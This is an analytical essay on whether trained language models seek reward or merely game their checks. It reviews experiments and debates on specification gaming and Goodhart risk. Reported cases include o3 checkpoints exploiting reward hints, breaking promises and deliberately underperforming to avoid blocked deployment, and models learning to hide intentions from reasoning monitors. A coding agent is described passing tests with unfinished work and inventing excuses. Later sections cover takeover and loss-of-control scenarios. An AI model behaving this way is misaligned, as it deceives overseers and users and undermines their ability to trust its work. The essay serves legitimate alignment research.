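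This is one person's experience, reported without counts. It is also better evidence against the model aiming to please that user than against it aiming to satisfy an unseen grader, since nothing the user said would have changed the model's beliefs about a grader. In the comments, a researcher objected that models do adapt to what they believe graders want. The two could both be right about the same model, because the post's author had already accepted that models do this in some contexts, and held that habits are more visible in everyday use.

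### Exploiting flaws that training never rewarded

If a system exploits scoring flaws only out of habit, its exploits should resemble the ones training reinforced. Researchers can therefore leave some flaws out of training and check whether the system exploits them anyway.

Marks and colleagues used this approach in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model on synthetic documents describing what reward models supposedly prefer. The model then acted on those preferences, including some that its training had never rewarded. This is hard to explain if the model had only learned a separate habit for each exploit. But the researchers trained the tendency in deliberately, so the experiment shows that the test can detect such a system, not that ordinary training produces one.

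The test also cannot distinguish a system that wants to pass any check it meets from one that wants the score, because both would exploit an unfamiliar flaw. Nor does it show why a system wants the score.

### Choosing between the task and the reward

A more direct test makes the system choose between doing what someone asked and doing what earns reward. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* (2026) describes a very small version in which the model has to output a number. A hint suggests that an odd number will earn reward, while the instructions call for something else. The researchers compared three versions of OpenAI's o3: an early and a late checkpoint (saved copies of the model) from training aimed at capabilities, and the released model, which had also gone through safety training.

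The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the other two under every wording of the instructions. It sometimes did so even when told that exploiting the hint would be misaligned. When warned that humans would review its reasoning if it exploited the hint, it sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff. When the researchers wrote the hint in an esoteric programming language that is notoriously hard to read, the late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and followed it.

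A fixed habit is a poor explanation for that much effort. But the rewarded number is also the one that passes the check, so the test can't show whether the system is aiming at the score or only at passing the check. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to give the system a choice in which passing the check earns no reward.

A researcher also cannot assume that the model believes a consequence just because the prompt states it. The post warns against this and describes its results as showing which interpretation of the situation the model leans towards.

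Commenters disagreed about the late checkpoint's goal. One argued that only a system close to valuing reward within the episode would follow such an obvious hint, because a system with longer-term plans would avoid revealing that it games its graders. The post's author replied that nothing in training up to that point had penalized visible gaming, so a system with longer-term plans had no reason to expect a penalty for it. The author concluded that "we can't tell what it is".

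### Changing what the system believes about its grader

A model that reads about a grader's preferences in its prompt may not believe what it reads, and it may also recognize that it is being tested. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to get around the first problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In one example, a model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that choice.

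The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs by training it further. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, set in a world where the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents describe what each authority prefers but not how AI systems respond, so a model can't just imitate behaviour it has read about.

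The documents cover a second authority because an early attempt with only one failed. Models inferred that the other authorities agreed with it, so a model that adopted the grader's preferred style might have been trying to please its users.

The measure is the difference in log-odds between the two copies:

gap = logit(rate when the grader favours the behaviour) − logit(rate when the other authority favours it)

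where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

To validate the measure, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure mostly identified the right authority, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. The researchers attribute this partly to weak training and partly to the original model, which already leaned towards the grader. A small positive gap is therefore hard to interpret on its own, and comparing versions of a model is more informative.

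#### Results for o3 during training

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints of o3 from before its safety training. They first tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the late checkpoint sided with the grader more than the early one. When the documents described a disagreement between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less over training.

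They then tested a choice with higher stakes. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete a coding task. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise. The last column applies the gap formula to these rates.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap in log-odds |
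|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A habit of breaking promises would produce similar rates in both conditions. So would a fixed goal of making the tests pass, because the tool helps with the task either way. The late checkpoint usually kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though the leadership in that world wanted the task finished. This is the best evidence so far that a real training run made a model's behaviour depend on what it thought would score well. The pattern also appeared in a second scenario, where the model could falsify reports.

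The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents as it did in the 87% condition. The large gap therefore comes mostly from the documents about a grader that rewards honesty. One explanation is that the model had already assumed its grader rewarded finished tasks.

Højmark and colleagues state that their definition does not distinguish wanting the score as a means from valuing it for its own sake. They tested one training run, and users never had access to these checkpoints. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked, so a result of zero on a new model could mean either that the model ignores its grader or that the documents didn't change its beliefs.

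#### Models that had learned to cheat on tests

The same method can show whether rewarding an exploit teaches a model anything beyond that exploit. Redwood Research had trained two open models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues gave these models the documents about coding style, which don't mention test files.

On short Python problems, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted its choice between loops and list comprehensions, two ways of writing the same code, towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points. The version that had learned to cheat shifted by 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. A narrow habit of editing test files would not explain these increases. Rewarding an exploit can therefore make a system more responsive to its grader in general, but the size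 of the effect may vary greatly between models.

### Giving the system a chance to change its own reward

A system that values the score for its own sake should alter its recorded reward when it can, even if that does nothing for the task. A goal of passing the check gives no reason to expect this. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) tested the prediction with a curriculum meant to lead Claude gradually from milder gaming to modifying its own reward function.

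By Turner's count, Claude modified the function in just 8 of 33,000 trials, or about 0.02%. Turner takes this as support for his view. It is good evidence that this curriculum did not make Claude reliably seize its reward, and it would still be if the true count were 50, or 0.15%.

Whether a system tampers with its reward function is limited evidence about its motives. A system that wants the score as a means to something else might leave the function alone if it expects someone to notice the change. A system that does change it may just be extending a habit of gaming that its training curriculum encouraged. Turner points out that tampering is only one form of reward optimization. A system could also choose ordinary actions because they maximize reward, and as of December 2025 he knew of no experimental data on that.

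### Reading the system's stated reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and some of it mentions reward. Turner lists four ways to read a sentence such as "To get higher reward, I should do X". The model may be saying loosely that X would count as doing well. It may be repeating a pattern from pretraining text, in which AIs often reason about reward. It may want reward as a means to something else. Or it may value reward for its own sake. Only the last reading contradicts his 2022 essay.

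A March 2026 post by Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, gives some support to the loose reading. They studied the same capabilities training of o3 and found that the model used "reward", "grade" and "score" roughly interchangeably. But as training went on, the model reasoned more about how someone might grade or monitor it, including in environments where its reasoning hardly got longer. It also searched its surroundings for a grader more often.

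One scenario bears on whether a model wants a score as a means to something else. The model takes a quiz and learns that doing too well will block its deployment. The released o3 deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% at the end of capabilities training, and OpenAI judged that it did so at least partly because of the consequences. In those samples the model gave up quiz marks for something else, which is evidence that it doesn't value quiz marks for their own sake. The model could still value some other score, because a model that suspects it is being tested may believe the real grader is looking for something different.

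A model's stated reasoning is more useful for detecting exploits than for explaining why the model used them. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that monitoring a model's reasoning caught exploits in coding tasks far more often than monitoring its actions alone. They also found that training a model to satisfy the monitor taught it to hide its intentions. The absence of any mention of graders in a model's reasoning is therefore weak evidence that it isn't aiming at the score, especially after such training.

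A model's written reasoning can be incomplete. In tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so at least 7% of transcripts contained such an action without the reasoning. They also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of graders during training. The model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so it had been using that representation. The result doesn't show why the model sought reward.

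Reasoning can also justify a behaviour that has another cause. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained versions of an open model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a written set of rules. They then rewarded these versions and the original model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Training with this reward led all of them to give harmful answers at about the same rate. In the versions trained on the rules, 92% of harmful answers came after the model reasoned that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% in the original.

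One of the rules was never to game an evaluation, but models that had learned the rules still learned to cheat on new coding tasks when the researchers trained them on tasks that rewarded exploits. Automatic monitors also caught a smaller share of these models' exploits. A model's sincere-sounding commitment to a rule is therefore a poor guide to what it will do after training that rewards breaking it.

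### Exploitation without any reward for exploits

A system can exploit its tests without wanting the score, even if training never rewarded an exploit. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) describes an experiment that provides an example.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. To pass every test, a program had to include a special case for the wrong one. In the system prompt, the researchers urged the model to do this and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. The model added the special case 28% of the time. The researchers then kept only 146 honest answers, with the reasoning that preceded them, and trained the model on these without the prompt that had encouraged cheating.

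On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated more often than before. When the researchers kept the prompt in place during training, the cheating rate fell.

The likely reason is that the model also learned from the reasoning. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified one as wrong. Training on an honest answer made the whole passage more likely, including the attention to tests, which sometimes led to an exploit on new problems.

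Another possible explanation is that a model can pick up traits from text written by a copy of itself, even when the text doesn't visibly express them. To test whether this explained the whole effect, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same answers. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated at high rates before this training, cheated less. But every model cheated more than it did after training with the prompt left in, so hidden traits can't explain the entire effect.

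The experiment used imitation, not reinforcement learning, and covered one kind of coding task. Training on the answers without the reasoning would be a useful further check, and several commenters requested it. The researchers write that this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models exploit their tests today.

The exploit became more common even though it never scored well during this training, so the simple account in which training reinforces whatever exploits the proxy overrates doesn't explain it. A learned tendency to think about tests is enough to explain it, without any desire for a high score. So if a system trained with perfect labels still uses exploits, developers can't infer that it is seeking reward.

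#### When exploitation spreads to other misbehaviour

MacDiarmid and colleagues found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that rewarding exploits during training also increased misaligned behaviour in unrelated situations. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* proposes that a model trained on shortcuts learns to treat its evaluator as an object separate from the task, and then applies this strategy widely.

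That is one possible mechanism, but a model might instead learn that it is the kind of system that cheats. Højmark and colleagues note that *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, partly prevents the spread. The exploit earns the same reward with or without permission, so if permission changes what the model learns, how the model interprets the exploit must matter as well as the reward.

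An interest in graders can also appear without the broader misbehaviour. OpenAI tested the late o3 checkpoint on two sets of questions from research on how this misbehaviour spreads and found no misaligned answers, even though the model reasoned a lot about grading. Successful exploits had been rare in that part of its training. Researchers therefore can't infer that a deceptive model seeks reward, or that a reward-seeking model is deceptive, without testing for each.

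### Turner's defence and his prediction

By late 2025, many people had concluded from the exploits in language models that Turner's 2022 essay was wrong. He replied that December that they had confused specification gaming with *reward optimization*, which means trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake. He argued that his essay was about reward optimization and that nearly everything researchers had observed was specification gaming.

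He divided his original position into three claims: that reward is not by definition what a trained system optimizes, that reward functions don't represent goals in realistic settings, and that systems trained with reinforcement learning won't primarily optimize their reward signal. Only the third is a prediction about systems. The first two concern how to describe training, so no number of exploits could refute them.

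His concession about pretrained models weakened this prediction. He added that language models may also have learned a stereotype of smart AIs as obsessed with reward and could act it out. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did, but still predicts that standard training won't produce it spontaneously.

He set conditions under which a published result would prove him wrong:

- Given a clear choice, the system takes more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward, more than 70% of the time and across diverse tasks.
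- The behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning. Nobody instructed the system to maximize reward or trained it on demonstrations of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering stored values or deceiving the process that assigns reward.

The o3 results don't meet these conditions. The 87% rate of broken promises is above 70%, but it comes from one scenario, and the model broke its promise to finish the task. The odd-number test does offer reward without the task, but it is a single toy problem, and the model never touches the reward signal. Neither experiment was meant to settle Turner's prediction.

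The last condition also makes the prediction narrower than his definition of a reward optimizer, which doesn't require tampering. Suppose a model always gave the answer it believed its grader would reward, in every kind of task, even when it knew the user wanted something else. If it never tampered with the reward or deceived anyone, it would fit the definition but wouldn't count against the prediction. So even if no one refutes the prediction, trained systems may still be aiming at their scores.

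The 70% threshold also leaves some room for interpretation. A model that chose reward in 95% of coding tasks and 50% of all other tasks would average 72.5% if the two groups were equally large. It would pass the threshold despite having no preference for reward outside coding. Researchers who test the prediction should therefore report results for each kind of task separately.

### Systems that pursue the task as checked

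Some readers accepted Turner's distinction but doubted that it mattered much. One thought that models like o3 want to "solve the task", but that their idea of the task is closer to what training rewards than to what people intend, so tampering with test code counts as solving it. This reader didn't expect o3 to seize its reward signal, but thought that if the trend continued, reinforcement learning would become unsafe for reasons similar to those that apply to pure reward optimizers.

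Another reader added that a deployed system usually has no reward signal to overwrite, so the two kinds of system might behave alike in deployment. In August 2026, METR found that agents in an OpenAI test seemed driven mainly by a wish to understand the scorer, which gives this argument some practical weight.

One reply was that the distinction changes what developers should protect. They must secure the computer that stores the reward if a system is aiming for the recorded reward itself. That security doesn't help against a system that is aiming to pass a check that accepts bad work. If future systems keep learning after deployment, developers will have a reward signal to protect then too.

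The boundary between tampering and specification gaming is not always clear. In one case that commenters discussed, a model told to make a function run faster overwrote the timer so that the measured time was zero. This looks like tampering if the timer is part of the reward function, and like specification gaming if the timer only supplies an input to it, as the camera does for the trash-collecting robot. A researcher who classifies exploits this way needs to decide in advance where the reward function begins.

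Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research propose a behavioral selection model, in which we should expect AIs to have motivations that lead to behaviour that gets those motivations selected. A set of learned habits can do this, as can a desire for reward or a long-term goal that the system serves by scoring well for now. All three lead to high-scoring behaviour in training, so that behaviour isn't evidence for one over the others.

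*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that systems that behave identically in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. A commenter on the original post argues that a system seeking reward or something close to it would probably behave in deployment much as it did in training, and that its unwanted preferences would probably be limited in scope and time. A *schemer*, which scores well only to gain the chance to pursue other goals, is much more dangerous because it may try to take over. The follow-up post also acknowledges that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them.

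Separating those two kinds of system requires telling whether a system aims at a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else, and the tests are weakest at this. The natural approach is to put the system in a situation where a high score no longer serves any further purpose. The toy environment's author reports that almost any such attempt led the late o3 checkpoint to reason at length about what the researchers really wanted to see, in a way that allowed nearly any interpretation.

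## Judging how much harm training pressure alone can support

Researchers can often show that a system exploits its score without knowing what it aims at, so it is useful to ask how much harm could follow if training has only made an exploit more frequent. A model whose programs print the expected test answers during training may do no damage if nobody relies on those programs, or if it doesn't do this in the programs it writes for customers.

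### From an exploit to a harm

An argument that starts from a demonstrated exploit and ends with harm needs four further premises:

1. The policy can reach the exploit in training, either by trying it or through smaller steps that each raise the score.
2. The exploit is costly, because it displaces something better or leads someone to rely on bad work.
3. The exploit carries over to ordinary use, where there may be no score.
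4. The exploit becomes more frequent or more damaging as systems become more capable or training continues.

A claim about a product already on sale can do without the fourth premise, but a forecast can't.

| Premise | What training pressure supplies | What run-time search would add |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | Exploits that the policy tries in training or approaches by rewarded steps | Exploits that the policy works out for the first time while acting |
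| Costly | Nothing, because the cost depends on the task and on who relies on the result | Nothing by itself, though a wider search has more costly exploits to choose from |
| Carries over | Exploits in situations similar to training | New exploits in situations unlike training, if the policy still has a score or check in mind |
| Grows | Higher frequency with further updates, but no fixed relation to capability | Better exploits as the policy gets better at planning |

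The biggest difference is whether exploits carry over to new settings. Suppose developers train the program-writing model only on tasks with visible tests, and a customer then uses it on a project where a manager approves each program after reading a summary. A habit of printing expected answers would be useless there, but a model that searches for whatever will win approval could write a misleading summary, even if no training episode involved a manager.

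The harm can be small even when every premise holds. Suppose the model uses its exploit in 25% of attempts during training, a fifth of customers' tasks resemble the training tasks, and the model keeps using the exploit at the same rate on those tasks only. Customers then receive an exploit in 5% of all tasks. If the model could have solved 30% of these without the exploit, training has deprived customers of a correct program in 1.5% of all tasks. In the other 3.5%, they would have received a faulty program anyway, but now it appears to work, which matters most to customers who don't check.

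### Policies that keep learning in use

Many systems stop learning before anyone uses them. A habit from training can then do harm every day without becoming more common. Suppose developers had frozen the toy policy described earlier when it used its exploit in 1% of answers. A million answers would contain about 10,000 exploits. If the developers had kept updating it on the same score, the exploit would have reached half of all answers after about 1,080 more answers.

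Continued updates also weaken the main limit on training pressure, because training now includes situations that were rare or absent before. An assistant may have seen few lonely users before release and then talk to thousands in a month. If flattery raises the ratings these users give, the updates will reinforce it. The policy still has to produce an exploit before training can reinforce it, but it now has many more opportunities to do so.

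The distinction is less sharp in practice. Developers may freeze each version but use ratings of one version to train the next, so the pressure acts between releases. A company can also put pressure on a frozen model through best-of-n sampling.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a 2026 post about coding agents, predicts that AI companies will train on real usage, partly to correct sloppy work and obvious cheating. It warns that this could teach systems to pursue longer-term success, which would include never having an exploit discovered. An exploit that a user catches the next day would earn less reward than one that nobody notices for months. Training could therefore favour the hidden exploit even if the policy did not represent why that exploit scored better.

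### Searching for ways to pass a check

A policy that aims to pass checks can find new exploits, not just repeat habits, even if it doesn't value reward. It can do this in situations unlike training as long as it recognizes something there as a check, such as an unfamiliar test suite or a customer's acceptance form.

Without a check to pass, this policy has nothing to search for, so a claim that it would cause harm in that situation requires separate evidence about its behavior. If the check is broad, though, interfering with a great deal could help the policy pass. Editing one file may be enough to pass a unit test, but if the check is the number of accidents reported next year, it may help to control who can report them.

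Redwood Research speculates that current agents pursue something like apparent success, driven mostly by a mixture of motives that did well in training. It argues that a much more capable system of this kind might take over because that would be the most reliable way to appear successful. For that to happen, the system's idea of success would have to become broader and longer-term. A rising exploit rate on short coding tasks doesn't show that this is happening.

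### Poor work and misled evaluators

The mildest conclusion from a Goodhart argument is that a system's work is worse than its scores indicate. This can be true even if the quality of the work has not fallen. In the earlier example of 200 programming tasks, training added 60 passes on the visible tests but only six on the hidden ones. Training pressure alone can cause this kind of gap, as controlled experiments have repeatedly demonstrated.

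A stronger conclusion is that training produces systems that systematically mislead their evaluators, whether or not the systems intend to. This happens only if evaluators make consistent mistakes. Random errors give training no particular behaviour to reinforce, but if evaluators never read the appendix, for example, training can reinforce reporting problems there. The experiments by Wen and colleagues, in which trained models won more approval for wrong answers, support this conclusion for evaluators with little time.

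Training pressure alone doesn't show that the system will still mislead evaluators after they change how they check. If they start reading the appendix, a habit of hiding problems there stops working, at least until further training reinforces a different habit. A policy that searches for ways to pass checks, however, might find another place to hide problems at once.

The harm depends on what the misled evaluators are deciding. Redwood Research is especially worried about AI safety research, because it is hard to judge and developers may rely on AI systems to do much of it. Poor research that looks convincing could lead developers to trust a later, more powerful system that isn't safe. Training pressure on today's systems could therefore contribute to a very large harm, but anyone arguing this would also need evidence that the later system was dangerous.

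### Christiano's account of losing control gradually

In part one of *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes how pursuing measurable goals could lead to catastrophe. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. But they can't rely on trial and error to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for her, because no quick measurement shows whether he decided well. Machine learning makes measurable goals much easier to pursue, and Christiano expects the gap between them and hard-to-measure goals to widen.

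The account then proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Institutions use machine learning to improve measures such as profit and reported security. For a while, people really do get richer.
2. The measures separate from what people wanted. Companies increasingly profit by manipulating consumers and influencing regulators, and police forces make people feel safe by hiding failures and suppressing complaints.
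3. People improve the measures and add rules against abuse. Eventually the systems become too complicated for human reasoning, so people hand this work to automated processes that optimize simple measures of their own.
4. Systems pursuing simple goals end up opposing large attempts at reform. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily.
5. Human intentions lose their influence over society, possibly without any moment at which people agree that things have gone wrong.

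In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people might be unable to reverse these changes. They would have built a collective system that was much more powerful than they were and could stop them, and they would have no alternative to it.

Institutions do much of the optimizing in this account. They keep choosing new strategies and retraining systems, so the pressure continues even if they freeze each policy after training. Training and institutional selection could produce the first two steps even if no system values reward. But Christiano also mentions modelling Bob's behaviour and searching for actions that would win his vote, which is closer to run-time search.

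Resistance to reform is harder to explain by training pressure alone. Lobbying software might have learned to oppose regulation because doing so raised profits in many earlier disputes. To oppose a new kind of reform, the software would probably need to predict how the reform would affect its goal. The claim that people can't recover therefore needs more support than the claim that measures will become misleading.

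Christiano limited what part one implies in comments under the post, where he wrote that developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people, even with simple objectives such as producing outcomes that look acceptable on video. He thought people should worry about AI killing everyone only because of *inner alignment* failures, in which a system acquires goals that differ from its training objective. Part two of *What failure looks like* describes one such failure, in which policies that seek influence would do well in training because good performance helps them gain influence. Christiano didn't know how often training would find such policies.

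Christiano also wrote that in his median forecast, people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he thought they would most likely still prevent the most obvious disasters, at least for a while. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that he thought such intermediate outcomes were unstable. He expected people to use fairly well-aligned AI, if they had it, to build better-aligned systems and undo much of the damage, but to lose nearly all control if they had already lost the power to do so. Another commenter expected people to use AI to strengthen their own reasoning, which would undercut the premise that human reasoning falls too far behind.

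In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson treats Christiano's account as a case of agency failure, where an agent doesn't serve the interests of the person it acts for. Societies already limit such failures with audits, courts and competition. Christiano accepts that the early stages would resemble familiar problems such as corporate lobbying. His account therefore depends on AI weakening these safeguards faster than people can use AI to strengthen them. This is possible, but measured exploit rates can't show whether it will happen.

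### Yudkowsky's claim about optimizing an imperfect target

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a stronger claim, which he calls Goodhart's Curse. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* explains that it combines Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse. Optimizing a proxy U for people's true values V tends to find cases where U is higher than V. Yudkowsky is concerned about a powerful AI that has U as its utility function. He has also suggested that small errors in a description of something valuable can remove most of its value. If so, a wide enough search would choose an outcome nearly worthless to people.

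An imperfect target is not enough to make hard optimization fail badly. Marklund and colleagues' theorem about optimal agents and the work on heavy-tailed errors both identify conditions under which it fails this way. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* quotes Arbital's admission that nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions for Goodhart's Curse, and concludes that optimizing an imperfect proxy is "sometimes fine and sometimes doomed".

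Extending the measured overoptimization curves is a poor way to fill this gap, though people sometimes try it. With the invented coefficients used earlier, α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n formula predicts that at 100 nats the gold reward will be 15 standard deviations below the starting policy's. Reaching 100 nats would take about 7 × 10^43 draws, far beyond the 60,000 that Gao and colleagues tested. The gold score is also only a reward model's rating of an answer, so a terrible score does not mean that the answer causes a catastrophe. Gao and colleagues' warning about models capable of manipulation is another reason not to extend the curve, whichever conclusion the extension would support.

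#### Replies from Turner and Pope

Turner replies that training is unlikely to produce a system that maximizes its reward function. He therefore advises researchers to stop looking for training objectives that would be safe to maximize. If he is right, a proof that the highest-scoring outcome would be terrible is weak evidence about the system that training produces.

Quintin Pope applies a similar argument to an older example. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed teaching machines to recognize human happiness in faces, voices and body language, then rewarding them for producing it. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligent AI would fill the universe with molecular smiley faces. Pope doubts Hibbard's plan would work, but he thinks the objection assumes too much. What a system learns depends on which rewards it received and what it was computing beforehand, not just on what would maximize the reward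 function.

Pope also rejects the requirement that an AI's values withstand every possible input. Torture or starvation could make almost any person act badly, but people try to avoid both. An AI that knew which inputs could corrupt its values might likewise avoid them. This is a good reply to the claim that one weakness must lead to disaster, but it depends on the AI already having values worth protecting.

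His third argument concerns evolution. Yudkowsky cites the human taste for ice cream as an example of optimization producing unintended desires. Pope replies that evolution only shaped how people learn, and that people today learn to like ice cream because eating it is rewarding during their own lives. He concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. He admits this isn't easy, because developers often use learned reward functions without knowing exactly what those functions reward.

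That admission supports the weaker conclusions. A reward model that overrates flattery rewards a bad action, so by Pope's own account, its developer should expect more flattery. The toy policy came to depend almost entirely on its exploit even though it could not represent its score, so Goodhart risk does not require a reward optimizer. Some people dismiss all such risk because nobody has found one, which is a mistake. They also overlook evidence that some trained models adjust their behaviour to what they believe a grader wants.

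#### What defenders answer

Yudkowsky can accept much of Turner's argument. In *AGI Ruin*, he argues that even training on an exact and simple objective doesn't produce a system that pursues that objective. He expects a powerful system to acquire some other goal and search for ways to achieve it. Evidence that a system doesn't aim at reward therefore doesn't refute his forecast. But the forecast still needs evidence that training will produce both such a goal and a powerful search for ways to achieve it, and an exploit doesn't establish either.

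A second answer, from MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, is that developers must succeed on the "first critical try". Yudkowsky allows that people could solve alignment with a century and unlimited retries. If the first serious mistake would be fatal, finding and correcting exploits in weaker systems may not be enough. But whether it would be fatal is a separate question from whether scores are imperfect.

In the comments on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a critic objected that training a policy differs from selecting high-scoring outputs. A defender agreed that gradient descent has its own tendencies, but argued that developers would have to design those tendencies to favour true value over scoring errors. Since Gao and colleagues found similar relative overoptimization under both methods, the defender assumed by default that training does about as well as selection. That default is reasonable for tasks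 like the ones Gao and colleagues studied, but their experiments are much weaker evidence about a powerful system facing choices unlike any in its training.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticize the evidence for Yudkowsky's position more broadly, arguing that his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies on vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies. They have a stake in the dispute, since they were responding to claims that their own work will destroy the world. Their criticism counts against treating Yudkowsky's forecast as already established by measurements of exploitation, though it doesn't show that the forecast is false.

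### Assessing a chat assistant trained on ratings

Someone might argue that an assistant trained partly on user ratings will flatter people more and more until the result is catastrophic.

| Premise | Verdict | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | Supported | Language models already flatter users before training on ratings, and human preference data can favour agreement. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is a real example. |
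| Costly | Supported for some conversations, but the total is unknown | Excessive praise for a poem may do little harm. Agreement with a false belief about medicine could do a lot. OpenAI published no exploit rate for its update. |
| Carries over | Supported for ordinary chat | Users ask similar questions whether or not they rate the answer. There is much less reason to expect the same habit to affect, say, the control of a power station. |
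| Grows | Supported only under some conditions | A frozen assistant won't flatter more often because of its old training. Further updates on ratings could increase flattery unless another reward or a correction prevents it. Experiments disagree about the effect of model size. |

These verdicts support the conclusions that high ratings can overstate how helpful the assistant is and that training can make it mislead users who don't check its answers. Concluding that the harm would be catastrophic would require something more, such as institutions that depend on the assistant and can't correct it, or a system that looks for new ways to control what people believe. Flattery in ordinary conversations is not good evidence for either.

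### Assessing a coding agent trained on tests

Now consider a coding agent trained on automatic tests that sometimes passes them without doing the work.

There is evidence that models can find exploits during training. Researchers have trained models that learned to edit test files, and logs from other models record many different exploits. Outsiders usually don't know which exploits training reinforced in a particular commercial agent, because they can't inspect its training data.

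The evidence supports expecting costly harm from training pressure alone, especially when nobody checks the work. A Redwood Research post describes asking Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that it could run tasks asynchronously and respond to interruptions. The agent added new functions, but the program didn't use them by default. It also left out the interruptions and did no testing. The old tests still passed because the old code still ran, and the agent described the result as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. The main harm was wasted time, but the same behaviour in medical software could be far more serious.

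The evidence suggests that the behaviour carries over to difficult coding work, but the cause is uncertain. The author saw similar behaviour in everyday use, and Claude Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time on some kinds of task. These were unusually hard tasks with long periods of autonomous work, so the rate doesn't describe typical use. The author suspects that training rewarded work that looked complete on tasks that were hard to grade. Some of the behaviour seems more flexible than a fixed habit. For example, when an AI reviewer found unfinished work, the agent sometimes invented time constraints to justify stopping. But it usually admitted that the work was incomplete when the author asked directly, and a system determined to hide its failures would have reason not to admit this.

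Whether test exploitation will grow is unresolved. Benchmarks disagree about whether more capable models do it more often. The author gives about a 70% chance that it will become much less common within a year, and about a 45% chance that it will almost disappear, on tasks equally difficult for the models of the time. The author expects it to persist where even experts struggle to judge the work. Prompts and AI reviewers designed for particular problems fixed about 80% of one problem and 50% of another. Reviewers also seemed to judge projects less accurately when the agents had already used repeated reviews to guide their work, as one would expect if the agents had partly optimized for passing review.

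The evidence strongly supports the claim that passing tests can overstate the quality of this agent's work. It also gives good support to the claim that the agent can mislead reviewers on difficult tasks, though one person's experience can't establish how often. The case for catastrophe is much weaker. The agent would need access to something whose failure could cause enormous harm, and people would have to be unable to stop or repair the damage. Anyone who predicts that the agent will invent new ways to keep people from stopping or repairing it also needs evidence of run-time search that extends well beyond passing the current tests.
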